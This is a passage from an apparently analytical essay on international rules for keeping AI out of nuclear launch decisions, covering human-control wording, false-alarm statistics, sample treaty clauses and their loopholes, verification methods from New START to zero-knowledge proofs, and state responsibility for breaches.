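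Only the 2022 wording covers the hypothetical system, but that coverage depends on two words that a party could interpret narrowly enough to exclude it. A better text would probably keep "positive human action" for sending and carrying out the order, and separately state what a person must know before giving it.

In its reply to the UN, Russia argued that "meaningful human control" and similar categories have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. The objection has some merit, because an engineer cannot tell from the word "meaningful" what to build. Lin concedes that the word has no hard definition, but defends it because it at least makes people ask what the human is there to do. Raising that question is worthwhile in a speech, but a treaty has to specify what the human must do.

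Russia's own answer is weaker than its criticism. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and says that control need not be direct. Its list of acceptable means includes limits on targets and on how long a system operates, timely deactivation, trained staff, and testing in real operating conditions. The list also includes control over production and disposal, so careful manufacturing would count as human control. Either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" may intervene to change how the system behaves. The paper does not require a person to run the upper-level system, so one program supervising another might be enough.

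In the June 2026 paper, Russia goes further, arguing that even "AI" has no agreed definition and that discussing prohibitions is premature until states have a common "basic language". Yet the Outer Space Treaty has kept nuclear weapons out of orbit since 1967 without defining outer space. A clause can also avoid the word "AI" by listing functions instead. Russia rejects "reliability" as a subjective and non-legal category, although greater reliability is the first item on the paper's list of ways to maintain human control. A negotiator could still use that list. Russia has already accepted "timely intervention and deactivation" as a form of control, so the next step would be to ask how many seconds "timely" means.

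All these phrases rest on the assumption that a person who is free to refuse will sometimes do so. *Automation bias* makes refusal less likely. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, describes it as the tendency of stressed decision-makers to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. Saltini cites a report that Israeli personnel served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, the program that marked suspected fighters in Gaza. This evidence comes from conventional targeting, where staff handle many recommendations. A president facing a nuclear launch would surely take the decision more seriously, but he would have had no practice and might have no time.

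The Russian Federation argues that AI can reduce harm from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". That argument is reasonable for a drone operator who is exhausted or enraged. Lin takes the opposite view of nuclear decisions. He wants them made with wisdom, compassion and mercy, and thinks that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to decide. If he is right, the attitudes on Russia's list are part of the reason for having a human involved.

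### A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate

A person can have formal control but hardly any real control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an early-warning system produces a stream of alerts, most of them caused by things like sunlight, fires and space launches, and one alert in 100,000 is a real attack. A classifier, a program that sorts the alerts, flags 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It has just flagged an alert, and the president wants to know how likely it is that missiles are coming.

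Take ten million alerts. A hundred are real attacks, and the classifier flags 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 are harmless, and it flags 1 per cent of those, which is 99,999. Altogether it raises 100,098 flags, of which 99 are real. A flagged alert is therefore a real attack about once in 1,000 cases. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

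P(attack, given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

The classifier is still "99 per cent accurate", because it sorts 9.9 million of the ten million alerts correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate, even though it would miss every attack. But a president who hears "attack" and "99 per cent accurate" in the same sentence will very likely conclude that an attack is 99 per cent certain. Although he can refuse to launch, nobody has given him a reason to do so.

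The same numbers could mislead an officer in the opposite direction, because someone who handles alerts every day will learn that nearly all flags are false and may start dismissing them. Saltini warns about too little trust as well as too much. A duty to train operators would therefore not be enough, because the president may see one serious alert in his life and needs different help than the officer does.

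The answer also depends heavily on how common real attacks are, which no engineer can measure. If tension were so high that one alert in 100 was real, a flag from the same classifier would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. Deciding whether tension is that high requires a political judgement about what an adversary wants. A leader may have more information about that than the classifier has, which is a better argument for human control than a general faith in people.

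A clause could require independent sensors instead of "meaningful" control. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the classifier and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. If it flags the event too, the chance of a real attack rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 11. If a third such sensor also flags it, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But all three would flag only 97 per cent of real attacks, which a government worried about missing a first strike will dislike. The idea is already familiar to American officials, who, Su and colleagues note, use the term "launch under attack" for a launch based on warning from multiple independent sensors.

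"Independent" has to mean that the sensors can't all be wrong for the same reason. In 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet satellites to report missile launches that hadn't happened, an error that would not have affected a ground radar tracking missiles in flight. In 1979, by contrast, a training tape supplied false data that looked like a complete attack. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may also make the same errors, so counting programs is not a substitute for counting kinds of sensor.

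A clause could also require the display to show its error rates. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate from ordinary operation, because every harmless event is a test. They can only estimate the missed-attack rate from simulations, and the Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. The clause should therefore require a party to label the false-alarm rate as measured and the missed-attack rate as an estimate. Plain counts, such as "the last 1,000 flags were all false", would be harder to misunderstand than percentages.

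Minimum time is the most difficult of the three requirements. A rule that a leader must have ten minutes between receiving a warning and ordering a launch would in practice forbid launching on warning of a missile from a nearby submarine. India and Pakistan could hardly comply and still launch before impact. Governments would recognize that such a clause, though written about software, regulates nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* openly urges states to change their strategy by moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A more modest clause could require states to give decision-makers any time the software saves, rather than use it to launch earlier. No government would have to change its posture, though someone would have to establish how long the process took before the software was introduced.

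### Five sample clauses and how to evade them

A treaty could forbid states from delegating the launch decision to AI, forbid certain software in named functions, or impose duties to separate, test and document. The five clauses below illustrate how each type of rule works. No government has proposed them.

A clause on delegation could read, "No Party shall release a nuclear weapon unless a person with lawful authority has decided on that release after the event that prompted it."

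The word "after" is meant to stop a leader from switching on an automatic system and calling that the decision. Perimeter would still comply if its officers really had a choice. A government could evade the clause by keeping an officer in a bunker with standing orders to turn a key whenever a light comes on. The officer would be a person acting after the event, and his own country's law would determine whether he had authority. Britain could probably sign, but it might have to say that a submarine captain who opens a letter of last resort makes the decision.

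A state could also evade a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons by building an autonomous drone that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and declaring it conventional. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that a ban might have to cover all platforms that can carry both. That would close the gap, but it would also cover weapons that governments regard as ordinary, and their navies and air forces would oppose it.

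The clause is still worth having, because present restraint may not last. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", since the military had not yet fully studied the technology. His wording leaves open the possibility of doing so later. Greene argues that America's commitment also depends on circumstances, including the fact that its rivals have not built such systems. A ban is easier to adopt before any country has such systems to dismantle.

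A clause that names the functions it covers could read: "No Party shall use software trained on data to declare that a nuclear attack is under way, to select targets for nuclear weapons, or to recommend or rank options for their use, regardless of which network the software runs on."

Kimball proposes part of this. He would keep AI out of selecting targets for nuclear war plans and out of "adaptive targeting", in which software devises new strikes during a war. The clause covers the stages where the imaginary system went wrong, which the ban on delegation does not. It would also be much harder to sign. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast data streams. This doesn't show that AI declares attacks or picks nuclear targets, but American lawyers would want to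 know how close its current use comes to either.

Evading this clause mostly involves relabelling. A program could display "93 per cent consistent with attack" instead of declaring an attack. A staff officer could copy the program's ranking onto a slide and present it as his own recommendation. Engineers could also use a trained model to discover good rules, write those rules out by hand, and install them in a conventional program that the clause doesn't cover. Deleting "trained on data" would close that last loophole, but it would also forbid some software that nuclear forces have relied on for decades.

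An illustrative separation clause could read: "Each Party shall keep every system that detects or assesses an attack physically disconnected from every system that can authorise or transmit a launch. A person shall carry the assessment from one to the other, after seeing readings from at least two independent kinds of sensor."

Specialists call this a firebreak. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early warning from the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a human translating the output of one into input for the other, and Kimball wants them physically disconnected. A hacker who takes over the warning system, or a software fault that produces a false missile warning, cannot then trigger a launch, because the two systems are not connected. This seems the most promising of the five clauses, since engineers can tell whether two machines are connected without first agreeing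 on what AI is.

A gap between the two systems works much less well against persuasion. If the person between them merely retypes what the first screen shows, a false alarm gets through as easily as a true one, only a few seconds later. The sample clause therefore requires him to look at the sensor readings first. A state might comply on paper by showing him two readings that one program has already processed. It might also connect both systems to a third network, such as the one for conventional forces, and say that neither touches the other. A careful drafter would add "directly or through any other system", but that wording would conflict with the Pentagon's plans to integrate the two.

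An illustrative clause on testing could read: "No Party shall put warning software into service, or return it to service after a change, until a team that did not build it has tested it. Every alert shall show the software's measured rate of false alarms and the basis of any estimate of missed attacks."

This clause would at least stop a president from hearing "99 per cent accurate" with no explanation. Russia should find it hard to oppose in principle, because it has listed testing among its own means of control. But Russia's version involves testing in real operating conditions, which aren't available for a nuclear attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis, and that war games and exercises are crucial but insufficient. Passing a test would therefore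 be weaker evidence of reliability for these systems than for an aircraft.

A government could easily cheat by choosing lenient tests, or by testing the software at a cautious setting and then lowering the alarm threshold when a crisis began. It would say that adjusting a setting is not "a change". The clause also has no pass mark. A drafter could add a maximum rate of false alarms, but engineers can meet almost any such figure by making the program less sensitive, which would make the state miss more real attacks.

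> *Illustrative clause on records.* Each Party shall keep for 25 years a record of every version of its warning and decision-support software, the data used to train it, its test results, and the name of the official who approved it.

Many states might tolerate this one because the records would stay in the country. The Arms Control Association would go further and require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A party could evade the sample clause by keeping records that are accurate but useless, or by buying a model from a company that refuses to disclose its training data and writing "supplier's data" in the file. Whether another government could see the file is a separate problem, but even an unseen file has some effect, because an official who has to personally sign for a program has a reason to ask how often it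 is wrong.

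## How compliance could be checked

Under the sample clause on records, each state would keep files that its rivals could not read. Rivals would want more before giving up anything valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. The best recent model for checking a nuclear agreement is New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons from 2011 to 2026. Missiles are large and hard to alter quickly, which made its inspectors' work easier.

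### What New START inspectors could count

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other 18 times a year, including ten times at sites with deployed weapons, according to the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010). The inspectors came at short notice, chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but each needed its own cover so that inspectors could still count them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes these visits as a deterrent to cheating.

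Every missile and bomber also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could compare with the data the two countries had exchanged. Each country had 48 hours to report a missile after it left the factory. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and they exchanged flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

Inspecting a small sample of missiles was enough to make cheating risky. Suppose Russia had loaded extra warheads onto one missile in ten, and each of ten visits a year examined one missile at random. The chance of catching at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Sampling works because a crew can't secretly remove warheads from a missile between the inspectors' arrival and the count.

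Engineers can delete a forbidden version of a program before the inspectors arrive and reinstall it from a copy a few minutes after they leave. Finding permitted software therefore shows only what one computer held during one visit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes a similar problem in data centres, where no physical trace distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

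Even with a complete copy of a warning program, an inspector might not know how it would behave in a crisis. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could use a detector to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to explain the workings of neural networks in concepts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

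Inspecting software also creates a greater security risk for the host than inspecting weapons. Knowing that a missile carries three warheads does not help anyone destroy it, but reading a warning program shows which signals it classifies as sunlight and how many sensors have to agree before it raises an alarm. An attacker could use that knowledge to disguise a launch, and a hacker could use it to fake one. A government that complied fully with a treaty would still have good reason to keep inspectors away from the code.

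New START's inspections ended well before the treaty did. The United States and Russia agreed to suspend them in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia later refused to resume them. On February 28, 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending key provisions, including inspections and data exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States then withheld its own data. American officials did not detect Russia exceeding the treaty's limits, but they reported three years in a row that they could not confirm the number of warheads without inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

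New START expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. The two governments no longer let each other count missiles, so anyone proposing inspections of nuclear software is asking for more access than they now allow.

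### Enough transparency, but not too much

Arms control agreements could save states a great deal of money, but states rarely make them. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but usually refuses because the inspectors would also learn how to attack it.

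Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. The agreement deters secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period. W is the cheating state's expected payoff once it has the new weapon, and V is its expected payoff if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the extra value the deal creates, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance and later take away. The cheating state loses that reward if its effort succeeds and becomes known, or if the effort has not yet succeeded but the other state detects it, which has probability τ. The factor δ makes later gains and losses count for slightly less than immediate ones.

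The agreement also has to be safe for the state that admits inspectors. Its rival could use what the inspectors learn to attack it or to arm more effectively. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If the total the two states could gain from these actions is greater than the total benefit they would share under the agreement, one of them will break it.

A simplified version of the two conditions is:

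- chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from cheating
- value of the agreement > security cost of access

This simplified version treats the loss of security as fixed. In the full model, the loss arises because the rival is tempted to exploit what it has seen.

Two countries can both want a deal and still fail to reach one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they are considering a ban on trained programs that declare an attack. A country would gain 20 units by secretly breaking the ban and lose 50 if caught, counting the end of the agreement and the rival's response, so the chance of detection has to be above 40 per cent to deter cheating. The agreement is worth 30 units to each country, so the deal fails if that chance of detection requires access that would harm either country's security by more than 30.

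Spies and satellites alone would detect a violation 10 per cent of the time. Inspectors who read code could do better, but the host would lose 12 units in exposed secrets for every additional ten percentage points. Reaching 40 per cent would mean losing 36 units, which is more than the agreement is worth. If the host accepted a loss of only 30, the inspectors would reach 35 per cent and a state would still gain by cheating, so no amount of access to the code makes a deal possible.

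Now suppose the countries agree to keep warning computers disconnected from launch computers, so inspectors can trace cables instead of reading code. If this lowers the cost of each additional ten percentage points of detection to 4 units and the other numbers stay the same, any chance of detection between 40 and 85 per cent satisfies both conditions.

| What the inspectors use | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating (must exceed 20) | Security cost (must be below 30) | Deal possible? |
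|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 10% | 5 | 0 | No |
| Limited access to code | 30% | 15 | 24 | No |
| Wider access to code | 50% | 25 | 48 | No |
| Access to cables | 50% | 25 | 16 | Yes |

Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a less intrusive check of this kind. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for access to a single production facility. They devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the facility was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. Both sides knew that the system could miss some violations, but it would catch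 enough.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows the danger of having no such check. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. The problem is extreme for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An attacker would want to destroy the same facilities that an inspector would ask to visit, so a state's refusal to open them would be weak evidence of a violation.

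Two of the model's assumptions seem optimistic for software. One is that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, to bargain from strength. A government that had secretly automated its warning assessments would have little reason to announce it, so a violation might last for years. The other is that the watching state never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of such mistakes would not change their results, but deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. A state that retrained its warning software every few months could arouse suspicion each time.

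### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Most military technology also has civilian uses, and some of it is much easier to control than the rest. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector might learn about other things while examining it. Among 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, they found that states had the best record of agreeing on limits when military use was easy to recognise and the technology had few other uses, as with long-range missiles.

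Missiles were not always easy to tell apart from space rockets. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles. American negotiators wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and left from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

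In the 1978–79 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as such a weapon, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used by both the military and the civilian economy and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Checking compliance for these technologies takes intrusive inspections, which would reveal more than states can safely disclose. Of the five technologies they place in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a significant arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed.

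They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, since the signs of its purpose lie in source code that states will not want to disclose. This is a forecast, because their data exclude AI. The data also exclude communications systems and technologies used only as weapon components, so they don't directly cover NC3 software.

AI in NC3 may be easier to inspect than AI in general. Nuclear energy is also hard to distinguish from a weapons programme, but states accepted international inspections partly because nuclear energy facilities are isolated and reveal little about conventional forces. A warning program on a dedicated nuclear network would be similarly isolated. If the Pentagon connects its conventional and nuclear networks, as it plans to do where appropriate, an inspector on one could learn about the other. Keeping the networks physically separate would therefore make later inspections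 less revealing, and would also stop a software fault from spreading between them. But an isolated network would still hold secrets about the nuclear force itself, which may be the ones a government least wants to share.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should control behaviour where they cannot control capabilities. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late for a nuclear launch. States would have to look for smaller signs in peacetime, such as how crews train and what governments report.

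### What governments could tell each other

Governments can most easily exchange information they write themselves, but rivals must still be willing to exchange it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argued that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it, and found little sign that they were. A small opening came later, on November 19, 2026, when Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, but China's foreign minister said that working-level officials would stay in contact. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good.

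Those officials could start with published doctrine. It shows what a government is willing to say in public, and other states can compare it with that government's budgets and exercises. But it cannot show what the software does, and often it does not make clear what the government means, since the pledges leave "human control" undefined. Even vague wording can take a long time to obtain. According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Washington worked for a couple of years to get China to join the 2024 statement.

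Declared test standards would be more informative. A government could publish the maximum rate of false alarms it accepts, the kinds of sensor failure it simulates and the changes that require a new test. It could base these on the public standards for commercial AI that Perry World House mentions. A rival's engineers could then judge the quality of the standards, but they could not tell whether the software had passed or whether the version in service was the one tested. The two countries could also run their programs on the same set of simulated attacks, but either could train one program to do well on that set and deploy a different one.

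The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has promoted fail-safe reviews with partner organisations since 2020, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to keep nuclear systems safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and afterwards decided to put coded locks on its submarine missile systems. The reviewers work for the state they are examining, so they can have access to its code, staff and secret plans without exposing anything to a rival.

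Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants new reviews because AI may undermine those assumptions. AI may also affect nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis or cyber operations, so a review limited to the launch system would miss part of the risk.

States could share summaries of these fail-safe reviews. A useful summary might include which systems the reviewers examined, how many serious faults they found, and how many the government had fixed, without revealing where the faults were. This would show that the reviewers had done an examination and asked sensible questions, but a government could leave out the worst findings and readers would have no way to know. Still, a government has a stronger motive to review its systems honestly than to make an honest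 treaty declaration, because it is the first to suffer if its own warning system fails. Fail-safe reviews therefore seem the most useful of the available methods for reducing danger, although they are weak evidence that a state is keeping its promises.

Other states can sometimes check incident notifications, which the 1971 agreement already requires in some cases. If Russia reported that its software had mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, Norway would know whether it had launched one at that time. Other states would also learn from such reports what kinds of event cause errors in the software. But if no report came, they could not tell whether nothing had happened or an incident had gone unreported. New START's notifications were better evidence because an inspector could later look for the numbered missile, whereas a false alarm leaves nothing to inspect.

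Notices also have to reach the right people. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar operators. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

### What visitors could watch

Foreign observers could attend nuclear command exercises. European states have invited observers to large army manoeuvres since 1986, though a nuclear command exercise is far more sensitive. During a simulated warning, observers could time how long officers took to examine the sensor data and see whether anyone questioned the program. The organisers could also insert a false alarm. If every officer accepted it within seconds, that would suggest a weakness in human control that inspecting the code would not reveal.

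The host would know it was being watched, however, and could use older software for the day and choose its most sceptical officers. People also behave differently when they know that no missiles are coming. An exercise can therefore show that a procedure is possible, and sometimes that it works badly, but a good result does not show that the procedure would work in a real crisis.

Two-person procedures are easier to observe because they involve keys, switches and distances. In American missile control centres, designers placed the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both. A visitor could verify this with a tape measure and might learn little that would help in an attack, but would not know whether a hidden electronic route bypassed the keys. Having two people also does not protect against a false warning, because both officers check that the order is authentic and neither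 is supposed to decide whether the attack is real.

Inspectors would face a related problem with the sample clause on separation. They could trace every cable they were shown between two rooms and find no connection, even though a radio link or a cable elsewhere joined the same systems. Their confidence would depend on how much of the building they could see. The Arms Control Association proposes that states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks". Engineers from both sides could use those talks to design a separation that is easy to inspect, for example by putting the only permitted crossing point in a room that contains nothing else secret.

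### Proofs about software

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. States rarely trust anyone enough for this, because the inspector might be biased or a rival's spies might penetrate the inspection team. Some researchers hope that mathematics or tamper-resistant hardware could replace the inspector.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file changes the string completely, and nobody should be able to reconstruct the file from the string. A state could test its warning software, give its rival the hash and keep the software secret. In a later dispute, it could prove that a file was the one it had tested. The hash would work rather like the identifying numbers on New START missiles. But it does not show what the program does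 or whether any computer is running it.

Hardware could fill the second of those gaps. A chip can record which program it has loaded and sign the record with a secret key, and a more ambitious design would run only programs the parties had approved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses such "hardware enabled mechanisms" as a way to verify international agreements. It cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of one family of designs, and suggests a defence contract with the American chipmaker NVIDIA to develop verification hardware.

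That suggestion would be hard to apply to NC3. Russia and China are unlikely to install an American monitoring chip in their nuclear command systems, and the United States would not install a Russian or Chinese one. If each country made its own chips, its rivals would have to trust the country they were checking. It might help if the countries made the chips jointly and each side took random samples apart. Even then, a state could connect an approved chip to one computer for the inspectors and run the actual system on another.

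A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A state could, in principle, use one to prove that a program with a particular hash produced a particular answer from a particular input, while keeping both the program and the input hidden. Its rival would not have to trust an inspector or the chip that ran the program.

The proofs are very slow for large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares one proving system with ordinary use of the same model on the same kind of chip. Ordinary use produced 668 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, about 500,000 times as many as the proving system, which would need more than 12 minutes for each token. A president might have less time than that to decide on a launch. The comparison uses a 2023 benchmark, so the gap may have narrowed since. A classifier for missile warnings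 could also be much smaller than a language model, and a state could prove a sample of past results overnight instead of proving each one during a crisis.

Speed may turn out to be the lesser problem, because the proof covers only one calculation. It does not establish that the input came from real sensors, or that the state wasn't running a forbidden program somewhere else. Most of the duties that matter in NC3 are prohibitions, so checking compliance would mean showing that no prohibited program ran, which is much harder than showing that a permitted one did.

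Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes another proposal to track how much computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. That could work for the largest models, whose training requires data centres full of specialised chips. But a small warning classifier might need only a few ordinary machines, and the amount of computing would not show what the computing was for.

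### Agreements without verification

In the numerical example, spies and satellites alone gave a cheater an expected loss of 5. If the gain from cheating were 3 instead of 20, that loss would be enough to deter it without inspectors. Some agreements can work this way because a country would gain so little by cheating on them.

Other treaties have worked without inspectors because cheating was easy to see. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The Outer Space Treaty has no provisions for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but American officials expected their own intelligence services to notice a violation. These treaties are only partial precedents for software, because spies would find it much harder to track than ships or satellites.

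The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to a ban on AI in early warning, since a small laboratory can look harmless, and the convention has no inspection system. Ken Alibek, who helped run the secret Soviet weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991. The convention had neither stopped the Soviet programme nor convinced Soviet officials that the American one had ended. Without verification, such a ban could produce the same suspicion, and each side might then break it because it believed the other already had.

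Some evidence also favours the convention. More than 180 states have joined, and none of them openly claims a right to biological weapons. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States could cite the convention in demanding an explanation. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to some sites. The visits stopped within a few years. It is hard to say how much the convention restrained other states, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and many armies considered such weapons unreliable.

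The case for an unverified treaty is strongest for a ban on delegating the launch decision to a computer. No government is known to want to do this, so the gain from cheating is probably small. A state that left the decision with its own officers would also lose little if its rival secretly broke the rule. The rival's system might malfunction, but that danger already exists without a treaty. But a country that had destroyed its biological weapons and neglected its defences could be in serious trouble if its enemy had done neither.

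*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is more cautious. Because verification is difficult, it recommends that states manage the risk by limiting themselves. A treaty ban on delegation would require little more than such self-imposed limits, and it would give engineers a clear rule to point to if their superiors ordered a forbidden program. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from the few who defected.

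Warning software is a harder case because a government could believe that a faster program would give it a real advantage in a crisis, and a rival that kept the rule might fear falling behind. For this software, states would do better to agree on something that visitors can partly see, such as physical separation or independent sensors, even if the rule covers less of the danger than a ban would.

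## What follows a breach: international claims, courts and national law

Suppose a defector proves that a government has connected its warning computers to its launch computers, in breach of a treaty. No police force can make that government disconnect them, and using military force against a nuclear power would be more dangerous than the breach. A rule between nuclear powers can therefore be "enforceable" in only a few ways. A breach might give other states a legal claim or allow them to respond in ways that would otherwise be unlawful, and national law might threaten the jobs and budgets of the officials who broke the rule.

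### Whether a state answers for its software

The International Law Commission completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat most of them as customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct that counts as its own breaches a duty it owes.

The armed forces are an organ of the state, so what they do with their equipment is the state's conduct. The articles do not mention machines and hardly need to, because a warning program that an air force runs is equipment, like a radar. A state also answers for officers who exceed their authority or disobey orders, so it would be odd if it could escape responsibility by showing that its software did something nobody had told it to do. Crawford applies the general rule to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where a state is responsible for its acts and omissions regarding the nuclear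 weapons it controls.

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has told the UN that it considers the human decision-maker responsible for a decision to use force. That is a reasonable position on individual guilt, but it would not help Russia avoid a claim by another state, since the decision-maker would be a Russian official.

Attributing a breach to a state is harder when outsiders are involved. If a private company wrote the program, its programming errors are not automatically attributable to the state, but the decision to install the program is. If a foreign hacker took over the program and fired a missile, the launch might not be the state's act, because nobody acting for the state did it. The state could still be responsible for leaving the system open to attack.

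An error does not normally excuse a breach. The articles list six excuses (consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity), and mistake is not one of them. Force majeure comes closest, but it covers events that make it materially impossible to perform a duty, and a false alarm does not make it impossible to hold fire. A state also cannot use this excuse if its own conduct helped to cause the situation, and a government that chose and installed the software would find that hard to deny. A mistake can still matter if the duty itself requires only reasonable care, which is why lawyers still disagree about an honest but mistaken act of self-defence.

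In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed the aircraft was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Because of the settlement, the Court never ruled on whether the crew's mistake was an excuse.

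### Why the duty has to come before the launch

A state responsible for a breach must end it, if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the harm. Reparation can mean restoring what was there before, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology. None of these is much use after a nuclear strike. The largest modern compensation scheme paid out $52.4 billion for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and finished only in 2022. Iraq paid because it had lost the war and the Security Council could take a share of its oil revenue. Nobody could force a nuclear-armed state to pay in this way without defeating it first.

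A workable treaty needs duties that a state can breach in peacetime. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia's duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia was a duty to do what it reasonably could, but that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. An article requiring states to "prevent" an unintended launch could have the same defect, with no breach until a missile had been launched. If the article instead required states to keep two computers disconnected, a state would breach it as soon as an engineer connected them.

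Courts can find a breach of such duties even where nobody has proved harm. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken a duty to inform Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills beside a river they share. Argentina failed to prove that the working mill had polluted the river. It wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court refused to order this and treated the finding of a breach as sufficient satisfaction. Uruguay's failure to inform was over by then, whereas a forbidden connection between two computers would be a continuing breach, so the offender would have to end it.

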